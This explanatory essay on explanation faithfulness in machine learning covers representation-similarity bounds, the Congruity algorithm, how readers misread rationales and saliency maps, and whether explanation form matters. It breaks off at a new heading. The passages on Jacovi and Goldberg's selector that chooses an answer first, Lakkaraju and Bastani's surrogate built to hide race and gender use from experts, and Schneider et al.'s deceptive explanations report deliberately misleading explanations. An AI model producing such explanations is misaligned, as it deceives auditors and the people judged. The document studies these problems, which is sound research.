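According to the upper bound, two interpretations must be close if both have low compression, the representations are similar and the error terms are small. The lower bound is meant to show the converse, that very different representations rule out close interpretations. The other symbols come from the assumptions:

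- The two models' outputs differ by less than Δ on the task.
- A linear map can recover the output from each layer, and each layer from the output, with an error below δ₁ for the first model and δ₂ for the second.
- A change to a circuit changes its representation by at most *L* times as much.
- The distance between implementations depends only on parts of the circuit that the representation reveals, with an error below ω.

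The upper bound also assumes that at least one implementation of *A*₂ on the first model's architecture has a representation that meets the condition for δ₁.

Sun and Toneva present the bounds as proof that representation similarity is necessary and sufficient to characterise equivalence, but the lower bound never rules anything out. A lemma in their appendix shows that *d*ᵣ can never exceed δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ under these assumptions, so the bound's numerator is never positive. This is because if every layer is nearly a linear function of the output, and the two models' outputs nearly agree, then their layers must nearly agree too. The upper bound avoids this problem, but it is loose for any interpretation that leaves much of the network unspecified. The case for judging interpretations by representations therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

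### The Congruity algorithm

The experiments use an algorithm called Congruity, which compares two models without requiring anyone to interpret them first. Each round has three steps:

1. Make a variant of each model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. The variant should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Check whether the first model's representation is at least as close to its own variant as to the second model.
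3. Make the same check for the second model.

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of rounds in which the two checks succeed, then

congruity = 1 − | *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 |

If the two models come from the same set of implementations, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, so *p*₁ and *p*₂ add up to about 1 and the congruity is close to 1. If the models are clearly different, each is always closer to its own variant, and the congruity is 0. Success rates of 90 and 80 per cent give a congruity of 0.3.

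The formula can also give a misleading score. If one check always succeeds and the other always fails, the shares again add up to 1 and the congruity is 1. This could happen if one model's variants are all very similar while the other's vary widely, so the two sets differ. Reporting the two shares separately would be safer.

The result also depends on how researchers make the variants. If they alter only unimportant components, they assume that these components aren't part of the interpretation, so their choice of alterations sets the level of detail at which Congruity compares the models.

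### Three experiments

The first experiment used the 600 permutation networks described earlier, 100 for each of the six algorithms, so it is known which networks implement the same algorithm. Congruity was high between those that do. It averaged 0.43 within the family of four algorithms that sort the numbers, and 0.01 between that family and the two algorithms that look for duplicates. The 0.43 apparently includes comparisons of each sorting algorithm with itself, so the average between different sorting algorithms is probably lower.

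These results suggest that Congruity can measure degrees of similarity. For example, one sorting algorithm checks whether neighbouring numbers always differ by the same amount, while another checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The two share a first step, which a yes-or-no test of equivalence would not show.

The second experiment used pre-trained models, the GPT-2 and Pythia families, with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as the earlier one about Anna, Ben and the bag, which researchers call indirect-object identification. Earlier studies had found that small and medium GPT-2 use the same circuit, and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model. They replaced the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with the outputs those heads gave when the names were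 swapped. (Attention heads are the components that move information between words.)

Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters has the same interpretation as one with 160 million, researchers can study the smaller model and apply what they learn to the larger one. But models in one family also share training data and much of their design, which could make their representations similar for reasons unrelated to this task.

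Two pairs of models had unexpectedly high congruity: the 160-million-parameter Pythia with medium GPT-2, and the 410-million-parameter Pythia with small GPT-2. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest that the heads that copy names to the output may be subtly similar.

With the permutation algorithms, an unexpectedly high score would count against Congruity, because the researchers wrote the algorithms and know how they work. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the only check is the earlier circuit studies, and Méloux and colleagues give reason to doubt that such studies find the only valid circuit. The high scores could be errors or reflect a similarity that the earlier studies missed. Congruity can't distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't identify the algorithm that two models supposedly share. Someone would still have to interpret both models, at least in the surprising cases.

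The third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2, naming parts of speech from examples (such as continuing "tree: noun, run: verb, fluffy:" with "adjective") and predicting the next token in ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens and about the same for articles and prepositions. It was significantly higher for punctuation that ends a sentence and for closing brackets and quotation marks. Sun and Toneva had expected this, because predicting these tokens depends mostly on grammar. Congruity was slightly higher for punctuation in general and for opening brackets.

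The baseline of 0.48 is hard to interpret. It is higher than the average among the sorting algorithms, yet predicting any word in a text and naming parts of speech are surely not more alike than two ways of sorting ten numbers. Both tasks also ran on the same network, which alone may raise the score. A congruity score therefore means little without a comparison from the same experiment, such as the one between closing and opening brackets.

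### What interpreting an explanation has to preserve

Sun and Toneva use "interpretation" for an algorithm that describes a circuit. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) use it for something people do, which is to take an explanation and produce from it another that is easier to understand.

They argue that neural networks of any complexity are already explainable. One of their examples is a network that classifies breast tissue by density. Its weights and the pixel values of a mammogram together imply the classification. That counts as an explanation on a long-established account in the philosophy of science, which requires a valid deduction from laws or law-like statements. Adding layers leaves the deduction valid but makes it longer and harder to understand, which is the problem interpreting is meant to solve.

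Erasmus and colleagues classify interpretations in three ways:

- **Partial or total:** A partial interpretation explains the same thing in a different way. A total one changes every part, including what it explains, for example by replacing an unfamiliar variable *v* with "radiologically white tissue" throughout.
- **Local or global:** A local interpretation covers only some of the cases that the original explained. For applicants without many recent applications, the loan rule shortens to "deny if A and B".
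- **Approximate or isomorphic:** "Deny anyone with three or more factors" approximates the loan rule. An isomorphic interpretation has the same structure as the original in more familiar terms.

A small decision tree may be easier to understand than the network it imitates, but trees that imitate useful networks accurately tend to be very large, so they lose much of this advantage.

Erasmus and colleagues also ask how two explanations must be related for understanding one to help someone understand what the other explains. They think approximation or isomorphism gives some reason to expect this but doesn't guarantee it. Understanding depends partly on the person. For example, someone may understand a statement in one language but not an equivalent statement in another.

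The four standards of sameness help specify what an interpretation must preserve. It can't be required to preserve the recipient's beliefs, because its purpose is to improve on what the recipient could learn from the original. The requirement depends instead on how people will use the interpretation. The shortened loan rule preserves every decision about applicants without many recent applications, which is all those applicants need unless they are about to submit more. Rewriting the pair form as four either-or conditions preserves the decision for every applicant, but not the effects of deleting a check.

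Errors can add up when people interpret an interpretation. Sun and Toneva prove that if one algorithm is an η-faithful interpretation of a circuit, and a simpler algorithm is an η-faithful interpretation of the first, then the simpler algorithm is a 2η-faithful interpretation of the circuit. With an η of 0.04, as in the earlier example of a network that had learned the loan rule, two such steps could produce an error of up to 0.08. The simpler algorithm also preserves the circuit's causal structure, at the simpler algorithm's level of detail. There is no corresponding result about how much understanding each step adds. Erasmus and colleagues say people can't use their framework to judge whether an interpretation succeeds until someone has decided which features of an explanation produce understanding.

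## Whether a faithful explanation can leave a false belief

Suppose the bank tells the applicant who has all four factors that it denied them because of high debt and missed payments, which is the rationale {A, C}. If the bank means that removing these two factors would reverse the denial, the rationale is true. But the applicant may take it to mean that these two factors are enough for a denial, which is false.

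On one view, the rationale is still faithful, because faithfulness is a relation between the explanation and the model, and the misreading is a separate failure of communication. On the opposing view, an explanation has no definite meaning until someone reads it, so a definition of faithfulness has to include how the reader interprets it.

The recipient from the first section gives each of the three pairings a probability of one third. The misreading, "A and C are enough for a denial", is true only if A is paired with C and B with D. A recipient who believes it therefore becomes certain of the one pairing that the bank's intended claim rules out.

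| What the recipient takes {A, C} to mean | Pairings still possible | Profiles predicted correctly | Chance of success with two fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no explanation) | all three | 14 of 16 | 2/3 |
| removing both would reverse the denial | AB with CD, AD with BC | 14 of 16 | 1 |
| both together are enough for a denial | AC with BD | 12 of 16 | 1/2 |

After the misreading, the recipient predicts two fewer profiles correctly than with no explanation. The recipient is also certain that fixing one factor from {A, C} and one from {B, D} will secure the loan, but only two of those four plans work. The recipient now rejects fixing A and C, which would work and is what the bank's message was about.

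A recipient who knows that the message is ambiguous also ends up with less accurate beliefs. Suppose this recipient considers the two meanings equally likely and assumes that the bank picks at random among the pairs of factors that fit the meaning it intends. Two pairs fit the "enough" meaning and four fit the "reverse" meaning. The message then raises the probability the recipient assigns to the false pairing AC with BD from 1/3 to 1/2, and lowers the probability of the true pairing from 1/3 to 1/4.

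The bank could prevent this by stating which meaning it intends. Both sides can accept that remedy, since a bare list of factors doesn't specify the meaning. The bank could also look for a rationale that is true under both meanings, but only rationales with three or four factors are. Such a rationale provides no information, because the recipient already knew that three factors are enough for a denial and that removing three would reverse it.

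The two views really come apart when the claim is explicit and true, and readers still draw a false conclusion from it.

### Summary or justification

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness should take into account how people read an explanation. Their main example is a text classifier with two parts. A selector highlights some of the words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers have called the highlight faithful because the predictor provably received nothing else.

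Readers may take the highlight in either of two ways:

- **As a summary:** the system picked out the important parts of the text with no answer in mind, then decided on the basis of those parts.
- **As a justification:** the system reached a decision, then picked out words that support it.

The system guarantees neither. If the selector learns the task during training, it can choose an answer first and then pass on whichever words lead the predictor to give that answer. In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's invented examples, a reviewer likes a film about the history of Iran but is disappointed that it is short. The selector has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, so it chooses "negative" and highlights "disappointed". A reader would conclude that the system gave too much weight to one critical word. In fact, replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the answer.

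The selector could also signal its answer through the position of the highlights. To test this, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the answers of existing systems from the positions alone. For film reviews, they succeeded 69 per cent of the time with one system and 54 per cent with another, while guessing would succeed 50 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that this shows only that the predictors could have used the positions, not that they did.

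Under one pair of definitions, a method is faithful if it accurately describes causal information about the decision process, and a faithful method is also "human-aligned" if the model behaves as people expect from the explanation. Human alignment differs from plausibility, since a reader could understand exactly how the system used "Iran" in its decision and find the reason appalling.

These definitions partly support the first view, because they separate an explanation's accuracy from how people read it. Jacovi and Goldberg object that accuracy alone is not enough. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether "faithful" should cover both conditions, but the choice has practical consequences. An auditor who checked only that the predictor received just the highlighted words would approve the system that relied on "Iran".

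They propose changing the system so that one of the natural readings is true. The predictor first decides from the full text. The selector then looks for words that lead the predictor to the same answer when given only those words, and the system verifies that they do. For the loan applicant, this procedure could return {A, B} or {C, D} but never {A, C}, so anyone who read the rationale as "enough for a denial" would be right.

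However, someone who read {A, B} as "without these you would have got the loan" would now be wrong, because C and D would remain. The procedure makes one reading safe, but whether people adopt that reading depends on the assumptions they bring to the explanation.

### How people read saliency maps

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people project their own reasoning onto a model. Their theory concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. People start by expecting the classifier to give the answer they would give. They then compare the map with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and move towards the answer whose map is more similar:

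*P*(*c* | *e*, *x*) = *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) *P*(*c* | *x*) / [ sum over possible answers *c′* of *p*(*e* | *c′*, *x*) *P*(*c′* | *x*) ]

*p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) = λ exp( −λ [ 1 − similarity of *e* to the person's own map for *c* ] )

Here *x* is the image, *e* is the map and *c* is a possible answer from the classifier. *P*(*c* | *x*) is the probability the person gives *c* before seeing the map, and λ controls how quickly the map's influence fades as the similarity decreases.

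Suppose someone looks at a picture and assigns "toaster" a probability of 80 per cent and "quill" 20 per cent. The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the one they would draw for "toaster" and 0.9 to the one they would draw for "quill". If λ is 5, the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by about 20, which raises its probability to 83 per cent.

The researchers tested the theory on 89 images, 30 of which the classifier had labelled correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given. Forty-one people saw only the images, and another 46 also saw saliency maps. Two other groups, of 65 and 72 people, marked the regions they considered important for each label.

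Without maps, participants expected the correct label in 73 per cent of trials. For participants who saw maps, the theory predicted how often they would be right about each image, and these predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the results. The researchers did not preregister this test, but they preregistered six others, all of which supported the theory. Part of the correlation comes from the starting expectations, which the researchers took from the group without maps. But the full theory predicted the responses significantly better than those expectations alone, so people were responding to the particular maps.

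If misreadings follow a pattern, the designer of an explanation can anticipate them, which makes it harder to dismiss them as the reader's own mistakes. But the theory represents the map and the reader's assumptions separately, so a supporter of the first view could adopt it as a theory of communication without changing the definition of faithfulness.

The maps made predictions worse for 33 of the 89 images. But the researchers did not separately measure how faithful each map was, so this is not strong evidence that faithful explanations can mislead. Some of the maps may have described the classifier poorly.

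### Correcting projection

Yang and colleagues tried to correct this projection with maps and example images in their Bayesian Teaching experiment. People who saw the explanations predicted more of the classifier's mistakes but fewer of its right answers (see the section on recipients' beliefs).

The sizes of these two changes suggest that participants learned less than the overall gain implies. The odds that a participant expected a mistake rose by a factor of about 1.6 when the classifier was wrong, and by about 1.5 when it was right. Across all 631 participants in the experiment's 15 conditions, adding saliency maps raised these odds by a factor of about 1.5 when the classifier was wrong and 1.75 when it was right. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from people expecting more mistakes in general, which made their predictions more accurate because two-thirds of the classifier's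 answers in the experiment were mistakes. The explanations weakened people's false belief that the classifier interprets images as they do, but did much less to show them where it differs.

Carefully chosen example images helped people more than random ones when the classifier was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. Saliency maps and examples therefore corrected different false beliefs, and neither corrected projection in all cases.

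### Telling readers how faithful an explanation is

An experiment by Han and colleagues with students and doctors gives some reason to doubt that labelling explanations with their degree of faithfulness would prevent false beliefs, as a supporter of the first view might hope. After instructions on how to interpret both, each participant saw a highlighted image and a fidelity score, then rated the classifier from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The researchers told participants that every classifier was 97 per cent accurate.

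For chest X-rays, a highlighted region that made medical sense raised the doctors' ratings by 1.81 points when the fidelity score was high and by 1.11 points when it was low. Changing the fidelity score from low to high added only 0.82 points when the region made sense and 0.11 when it didn't, and neither effect was statistically significant. The doctors therefore made little use of the fidelity score, which measured how closely the explanation matched the classifier.

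The evidence that laypeople follow the fidelity score is weak. Only one of the four tests on laypeople was significant, and it involved doctors judging classifiers of male and female butterflies, a distinction the researchers hadn't taught them. The paper gives its significance threshold as 0.0001, but the calculation it describes gives about 0.0014. The butterfly result (p = 0.00077) is significant only under the calculated threshold.

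This experiment measured trust in a model, not what participants thought the highlights meant. It is evidence against relying on a label to prevent false beliefs, but it doesn't show that the reading belongs in the definition of faithfulness. If anything, it shows the danger of a definition that favors explanations matching what experts expect to see. Jacovi and Goldberg's condition avoids this danger because it compares readers' beliefs about how the model works with how it does work.

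The Yang experiments used ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2016, so their success rates are now mainly of historical interest. People may well project their own reasoning onto newer systems too, but these experiments can't establish that.

### Explanations designed to mislead

Someone can also design an explanation to exploit how users will predictably read it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender. They then produced a surrogate that imitated its decisions without mentioning either, relying instead on features that users would want to see, such as previous jail time and failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when they saw this surrogate as when they saw the model itself.

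Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation misleading if it leads users to trust a model that they shouldn't trust, or the reverse. They prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can meet their criterion for being potentially misleading. More generally, for an untrustworthy model *B*, a potentially misleading explanation exists if

*L*(*E*, *B*) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

*L*(*E*, *B*) is the error of the best explanation when it may mention any feature. ε_R is the error of the best acceptable model that imitates *B*, where "acceptable" means using the features users want and none of the prohibited ones. ε_A is the extra error from requiring an explanation of that acceptable model to be acceptable too. ε₊ is the largest error users tolerate. The left side is small when other features reveal the prohibited ones.

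The earlier surrogate "deny anyone with high debt or missed payments" could mislead in this way. It matches the loan model on every applicant if A always occurs with B, and C with D. If the law prohibited lenders from using the length of a credit history, a regulator who read the surrogate would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model does not use it.

Supporters of the first view can reply that the rule is faithful only on a weak measure, because it fails on the full set of 16 profiles and misdescribes the computation. They are right, but then fidelity on real applicants shows only that the rule and the model reach the same decisions for those applicants. The regulator reads the rule as a list of what the model uses. An evaluator who ignores this reading would give a perfect score to an explanation designed to deceive.

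Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, prove that someone can detect the omission of a feature if two inputs differ only in that feature and receive different decisions. Comparing an applicant who has only A with one who has A and B would reveal that the bank had omitted B. But if A and B always occur together, no such pair of real applicants exists, and an auditor would have to invent an applicant. They also prove that some consistent lies about decisions can't be detected without knowledge of the subject. For example, someone who doesn't know what cats and dogs are couldn't tell that a system had swapped the two labels.

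Their experiment with people provides less evidence about false beliefs. They recruited 200 participants and kept the 140 who took enough time and varied their answers. Each participant saw 25 film reviews, each with a classification and highlighted words. In the paper's example of a deceptive case, the system reports a positive review as negative and highlights words that support the false answer. Participants rated their agreement that the classification was correct at an average of 3.74 out of 5 for truthful cases and 3.58 for deceptive ones (p = 0.008). The small difference suggests that the deception often worked. But participants judged whether the classification was correct, so the results don't show what they believed about the system's reasons.

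### Testing the belief instead of the explanation

Researchers could directly test what readers come to believe from an explanation. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, distinguish an explanation's formal mechanism from what the recipient understands. They call an explanation effective if the recipient's understanding is coherent, meaning that further examples of the model's behaviour don't contradict it. They leave correctness out of this definition because nobody has the complete true explanation to compare with. If a recipient finds a contradiction, they can revise the belief and continue, so the contradiction isn't a failure.

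This would often correct the misread rationale. A recipient who believes the pairs are AC and BD is wrong about four of the 16 profiles. If all profiles are equally common, each new decision has a one-in-four chance of contradicting the belief. After eight decisions, there is still a 10 per cent chance that no contradiction has appeared. Jacovi and colleagues accept that someone has to set a limit on the search but leave its size open.

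But some false beliefs about the computation are consistent with every decision, such as the belief that the either-or program looks for a complete pair. Coherence is therefore a useful test of what people believe about decisions, but it can't replace comparing their beliefs with the model's computation.

### True of the model, false of the world

People can also read an explanation correctly as a description of the model and still draw a false conclusion about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* explains why this remains possible even when the model predicts well. Reliability compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither checks whether the model works in the same way as the phenomenon. The paper supports this with three cases:

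- **A shortcut that fails elsewhere.** DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of an image. These markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.
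- **A shortcut that works everywhere anyone can test.** If sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones, a network could rely on their position instead of the disease. More data of the same kind would never reveal this. Researchers would need a sick patient in a healthy patient's position, and they would have to know enough about the disease to arrange or simulate that case.
- **A model that is always right.** Two models could both match the phenomenon on every input, although only one has the same internal structure. A scientist with a faithful explanation of that model would believe something true about the phenomenon, but only by luck, because a scientist with the other model would have equally good evidence for a false belief.

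Researchers could require the model to have a structure they already know is correct. The paper argues that the knowledge would then come from the researchers' assumptions rather than the explanation. It adds that explanations can still suggest hypotheses if other theory or evidence supports treating those hypotheses as candidates.

Supporters of the first view can accept all of this, since they never took faithfulness to concern the phenomenon. It is harder to reconcile with the second view. If faithfulness included everything a reader concludes, a map that correctly showed a network's reliance on side markers would become unfaithful as soon as a doctor mistook the markers for signs of disease. Supporters of the second view therefore need to count only what readers conclude about the model. They can then still fault the rationale {A, C} when applicants misread it, but faithfulness doesn't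 rule out the doctor's false belief about the markers on either view.

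## Whether the form of an explanation matters beyond its content

The bank could send the loan applicant either form of its rule: the pair form (deny if A and B, or C and D) or the either-or form (deny if A or C, A or D, B or C, and B or D all hold). An explanation's content is the set of possible decision functions it rules out for someone who understands it correctly. Its form is how it expresses that content, for example as a rule, a table, a score or a picture. As descriptions of what the bank decides, the two forms have the same content. (As descriptions of the steps in the bank's program, they would make different claims.)

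### The case that only content matters

For the loan recipient, who is unsure only about the decision function, the literal listener's update in the model by Harding and colleagues is

*p*(*g* | *m*) = *p*(*g*) / [ total probability of the candidates for which *m* is true ]

if the message *m* is true of the candidate *g*, and 0 otherwise. The wording of *m* has no place in this formula. All that counts is which candidates it fits. Both forms fit the true pairing and neither of the others, so either one allows the recipient to predict all 16 decisions and choose two factors to fix that will secure the loan. Any measure calculated from the recipient's beliefs must give both forms the same score.

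*Conditional probing* (2021), a paper on measuring what can be learned from a network's internal values, makes a similar point about prediction. If a predictor may use any function, two representations are equally useful whenever a one-to-one translation connects them. A recipient with unlimited reasoning power could translate either form into the other before using it.

On this view, presentation also doesn't affect faithfulness. Rewording can't make a false description of a model true, and a bank shouldn't get a better faithfulness score for laying out its explanation more clearly. Someone who thinks form matters can accept this, because the dispute is about what recipients learn from an accurate explanation.

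### Equal information, unequal work

Real recipients of explanations have limited time and skill. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence between representations. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy to draw from what one states explicitly is also quick and easy to draw from what the other states explicitly.

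The two loan forms are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent. The pair form directly shows which pairs of factors are enough for a denial. The either-or form shows which pairs of changes reverse a denial, since an applicant who fixes both factors in a condition no longer meets it. A reader of the either-or form has to work out which pairs are enough for a denial by noticing that A never appears in the same condition as B, or C with D.

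The gap grows quickly with the number of pairs. If the bank denies anyone who has at least one complete pair out of *n*, each either-or condition takes one factor from every pair, so there are 2ⁿ conditions.

| Pairs | Combinations in the pair form | Conditions in the either-or form | Rows in a full table of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

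The bank can't shorten the either-or form by leaving conditions out. If it dropped "A or C" from the original rule, an applicant with only B and D would meet all the remaining conditions, and the description would wrongly imply a denial. The same argument applies to every condition, however many pairs there are.

The longer form is more useful for some questions, though. Any one of the 1,024 conditions tells an applicant with all 20 factors which ten to fix. The pair form also makes this easy, because the applicant can pick one factor from each pair. But suppose the bank denied anyone with A and B, B and C, C and D, or any of many other pairs that share factors. To fix as few factors as possible, the applicant would need to find the smallest set that includes at least one from every pair. Computer scientists call this the vertex cover problem, and they know of no method that solves every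 large case quickly. In the either-or form, with redundant conditions removed, the answer is the shortest condition.

Larkin and Simon divide the use of a representation into searching for the relevant items, recognising them and drawing inferences from them. They expect form to affect search and recognition most. In the pair form, a reader can find which factor goes with A by looking in one place. In the either-or form with ten pairs, A appears in 512 conditions, and its partner is the only factor missing from all of them.

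A diagram reduces search by putting the facts needed for an inference close together. The loan rule fits on a small grid:

| | neither C nor D | only C | only D | both C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **neither A nor B** | approve | approve | approve | deny |
| **only A** | approve | approve | approve | deny |
| **only B** | approve | approve | approve | deny |
| **both A and B** | deny | deny | deny | deny |

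The applicant with all four factors is in the bottom right corner. Fixing A or B moves them up the last column, and fixing C or D moves them left along the last row. Both lines contain only denials, so the applicant has to move in both directions to reach an approval. The grid has the same content as the two sentences, but a reader can see the answer without working through the logic. A third pair would need a third dimension, so this advantage is limited to small rules.

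A form also helps only readers who know how to use it. Larkin and Simon mention physics professors who complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, but a diagram is of little use to students who haven't learned to make physical inferences from it. Similarly, an expert chess player sees an open file (a column of empty squares that a piece could move along) where a beginner sees separate empty squares. Larkin and Simon based their argument on computer models of problem-solving, not timed experiments with people, so their work explains why form could matter but doesn't measure how much it does.

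### Information that a reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn the reader's limits into a quantity. They represent the reader by a set 𝒱 of prediction methods, called a predictive family. Each method *f* takes a message *X*, or no message, and gives a probability for each possible answer *Y*. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any permitted method can achieve:

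*H*_𝒱(*Y* | *X*) = lowest expected value of −log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*), for *f* in 𝒱

The usable information in the message is the reduction in this uncertainty:

*I*_𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_𝒱(*Y*) − *H*_𝒱(*Y* | *X*)

If 𝒱 contains every possible method, this is ordinary Shannon information, of which the loan recipient gained 1.58 bits from the sufficiency message. Xu and colleagues require that the reader can always ignore a message, so the average gain is never negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that a particular message can still make a particular prediction worse.

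Suppose the loan recipient wants to know the true pairing but has time to read only part of the bank's description, which lists the combinations or conditions in random order. In the pair form, the first combination, such as "A and B", is enough to identify the pairing. In the either-or form, the first condition, such as "A or C", shows only that A and C aren't a pair, which leaves two possible pairings.

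| Items the recipient reads | Usable bits from the pair form | Usable bits from the either-or form |
|---|---|---|
| one | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| two | 1.58 | 1.25 |
| three | – | 1.58 |

With two conditions, the recipient can identify the pairing if the conditions share a factor, as they do in four of the six possible cases. The Shannon information is 1.58 bits for both forms throughout, because it is calculated for a recipient who reads and understands everything.

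If an assistant rewrote the either-or form as the pair form, a recipient who reads one item would gain one extra bit. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, the theorem of information theory that computing on a message can't increase its information about anything else. The theorem holds for unlimited readers because they could do the rewriting themselves, so any prediction they can make from the rewritten message, they can also make from the original. A recipient with time for just one condition can't rewrite the message first, so the combined method "rewrite, then predict" is not in their predictive family.

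Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. A text and its encrypted version have the same Shannon information about any question, since someone with unlimited computing power could break the code. But a human reader can learn almost nothing from the encrypted version until someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that such processing makes existing information "more usable" without creating new information.

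Usable information also depends on the question the recipient wants to answer. An applicant who fixes only the two factors in the first item they read will get the loan if they received the either-or form, but will still be denied if they received the pair form, because the other pair remains. The pair form is therefore better for learning which factors are paired, but the either-or form is safer for a hasty applicant who wants to know what to fix.

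Researchers can estimate the measure reliably from data if the predictive family is simple enough. They can choose the family themselves for a language model or a linear classifier, but for a person they would have to find out what that person can do in the available time, which again raises the problem of discovering how a user reasons.

### Processing cost and failure to understand

The communication-first account of Harding and colleagues instead handles form by subtracting a penalty from the value of each message. Two messages with the same meaning can then differ in value if one takes more effort to process.

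Suppose the loan is worth 1 and reading each mention of a factor costs 0.01. With two pairs, the pair form mentions four factors and costs 0.04, while the either-or form mentions eight and costs 0.08. With five pairs, reading the whole pair form costs 0.10, while reading the whole either-or form costs 1.60, which is more than the loan is worth.

In Bayesian Teaching, the teacher's initial preference for simple explanations plays the same role. Yang and colleagues give the example of preferring shallow decision trees to deep ones. Both loan forms lead an ideal learner to the true pairing with certainty, so the choice between them depends only on the teacher's initial preference. If each additional combination or condition halves that preference, the teacher chooses the pair form with probability 4/5.

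Both methods assume that the recipient eventually reaches the right conclusion, however hard the message is to process. But a recipient who gives up after the first of 32 conditions forms different beliefs from one who reads them all. A restricted predictive family represents this difference, whereas a penalty subtracted from the payoff does not.

In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, Bohlender and Köhl (2019) define a representation of some information as explaining something to a group only if processing it makes a typical member of the group understand that thing. In their example, a car's navigation system leaves the motorway because it has received a message about an accident. The message log contains this information and may explain the route to an engineer, but it is too long and technical for an ordinary driver. A symbol marking the accident on the map might explain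 the route to the driver. By this definition, the either-or form with ten pairs is so hard to work through that it doesn't count as an explanation for most applicants.

Bohlender and Köhl still keep the information separate from its representation. The log contains the information about the accident no matter who reads it, so an evaluator can judge whether the log is accurate before asking whom it helps.

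### Experiments on form

Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman tested form directly in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. They showed people the same model either as logical rules, structured like the pair form, or as a score function. The loan model could not be used this way, because no scorecard reproduces it. But the rule "deny if A and B, or A and C" can be written as a scorecard, with two points for A, one each for B and C, and denial at three or more.

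People relied more on the model when they saw the score function, and they also made more costly errors. When the researchers made the score function look more complicated by using coefficients that weren't whole numbers, people behaved much as they did with the logical rules. This is like replacing the points in the scorecard above with 2.13, 0.94 and 1.02, which leaves every decision unchanged. The result suggests that people relied on the whole-number score because it looked simple, rather than because it was a score.

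This is good evidence that form can change behaviour when the decisions are the same. The published abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so it doesn't show how important they are. The content may also have differed slightly, because a score has a total and the logical rules don't. Readers might take a total far above the threshold as a sign that the model is confident.

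A larger experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg-cooking machine until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg. The machine had six settings, such as the egg's mass and starting temperature. An AI system recommended values, some of which were wrong. Each person first cooked three eggs with only these recommendations, then three more with an explanation of which settings to adjust. One group of 71 saw a bar chart, another saw a list of rules and a third saw a text. People had five attempts at each egg.

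Participants produced a perfect egg in 185 of 639 tasks without explanations (29 per cent) and in 344 of 639 with them (54 per cent). Their agreement that they understood the AI's recommendations rose from 3.38 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, and that they understood the machine from 3.12 to 3.70. The three formats did not differ significantly on any of these measures. For understanding the recommendations, the averages were 3.9 for the bar chart, 4.0 for the rules and 3.82 for the text (p = 0.58).

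The title claims more than this establishes. With 71 people per format, a comparison of two formats could easily miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation, or roughly 15 percentage points in the success rate. The ratings of understanding record what people thought they understood, and Bohlender and Köhl warn that feeling one has understood something is different from understanding it. The success rates are better evidence because they depend on what people did.

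The content also wasn't strictly equal. The text contained the same information as the rules, but the lengths of the bars also showed how much each setting mattered. If format had made a difference, this extra information could have been the reason. Practice may also account for part of the improvement over the first three eggs, since the explanations always came second, although the researchers varied the eggs to limit this. The order doesn't affect the comparison between formats, because it was the same for all three groups.

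The two experiments are compatible. In the egg task, people mainly needed to know which settings to change and by how much, and all three formats presented this fairly directly. Larkin and Simon's distinction predicts little difference when the needed information is equally easy to find in every form, and a large difference when one form states the answer and another leaves the reader to work it out. The egg experiment did not test the second case. Skirzynski and colleagues also measured a different outcome, how much people relied on a model, and people can rely on a model too much even if they understand its rules equally well in both forms.

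Earlier research is mixed too. Chakraborty and colleagues cite one study in which non-experts may have favoured visual explanations and another that found slight advantages for rules over examples. They also cite work in which putting saliency maps into words made them seem more helpful but less faithful, though this changed the content as well as the form.

### When the choice of what to show carries information

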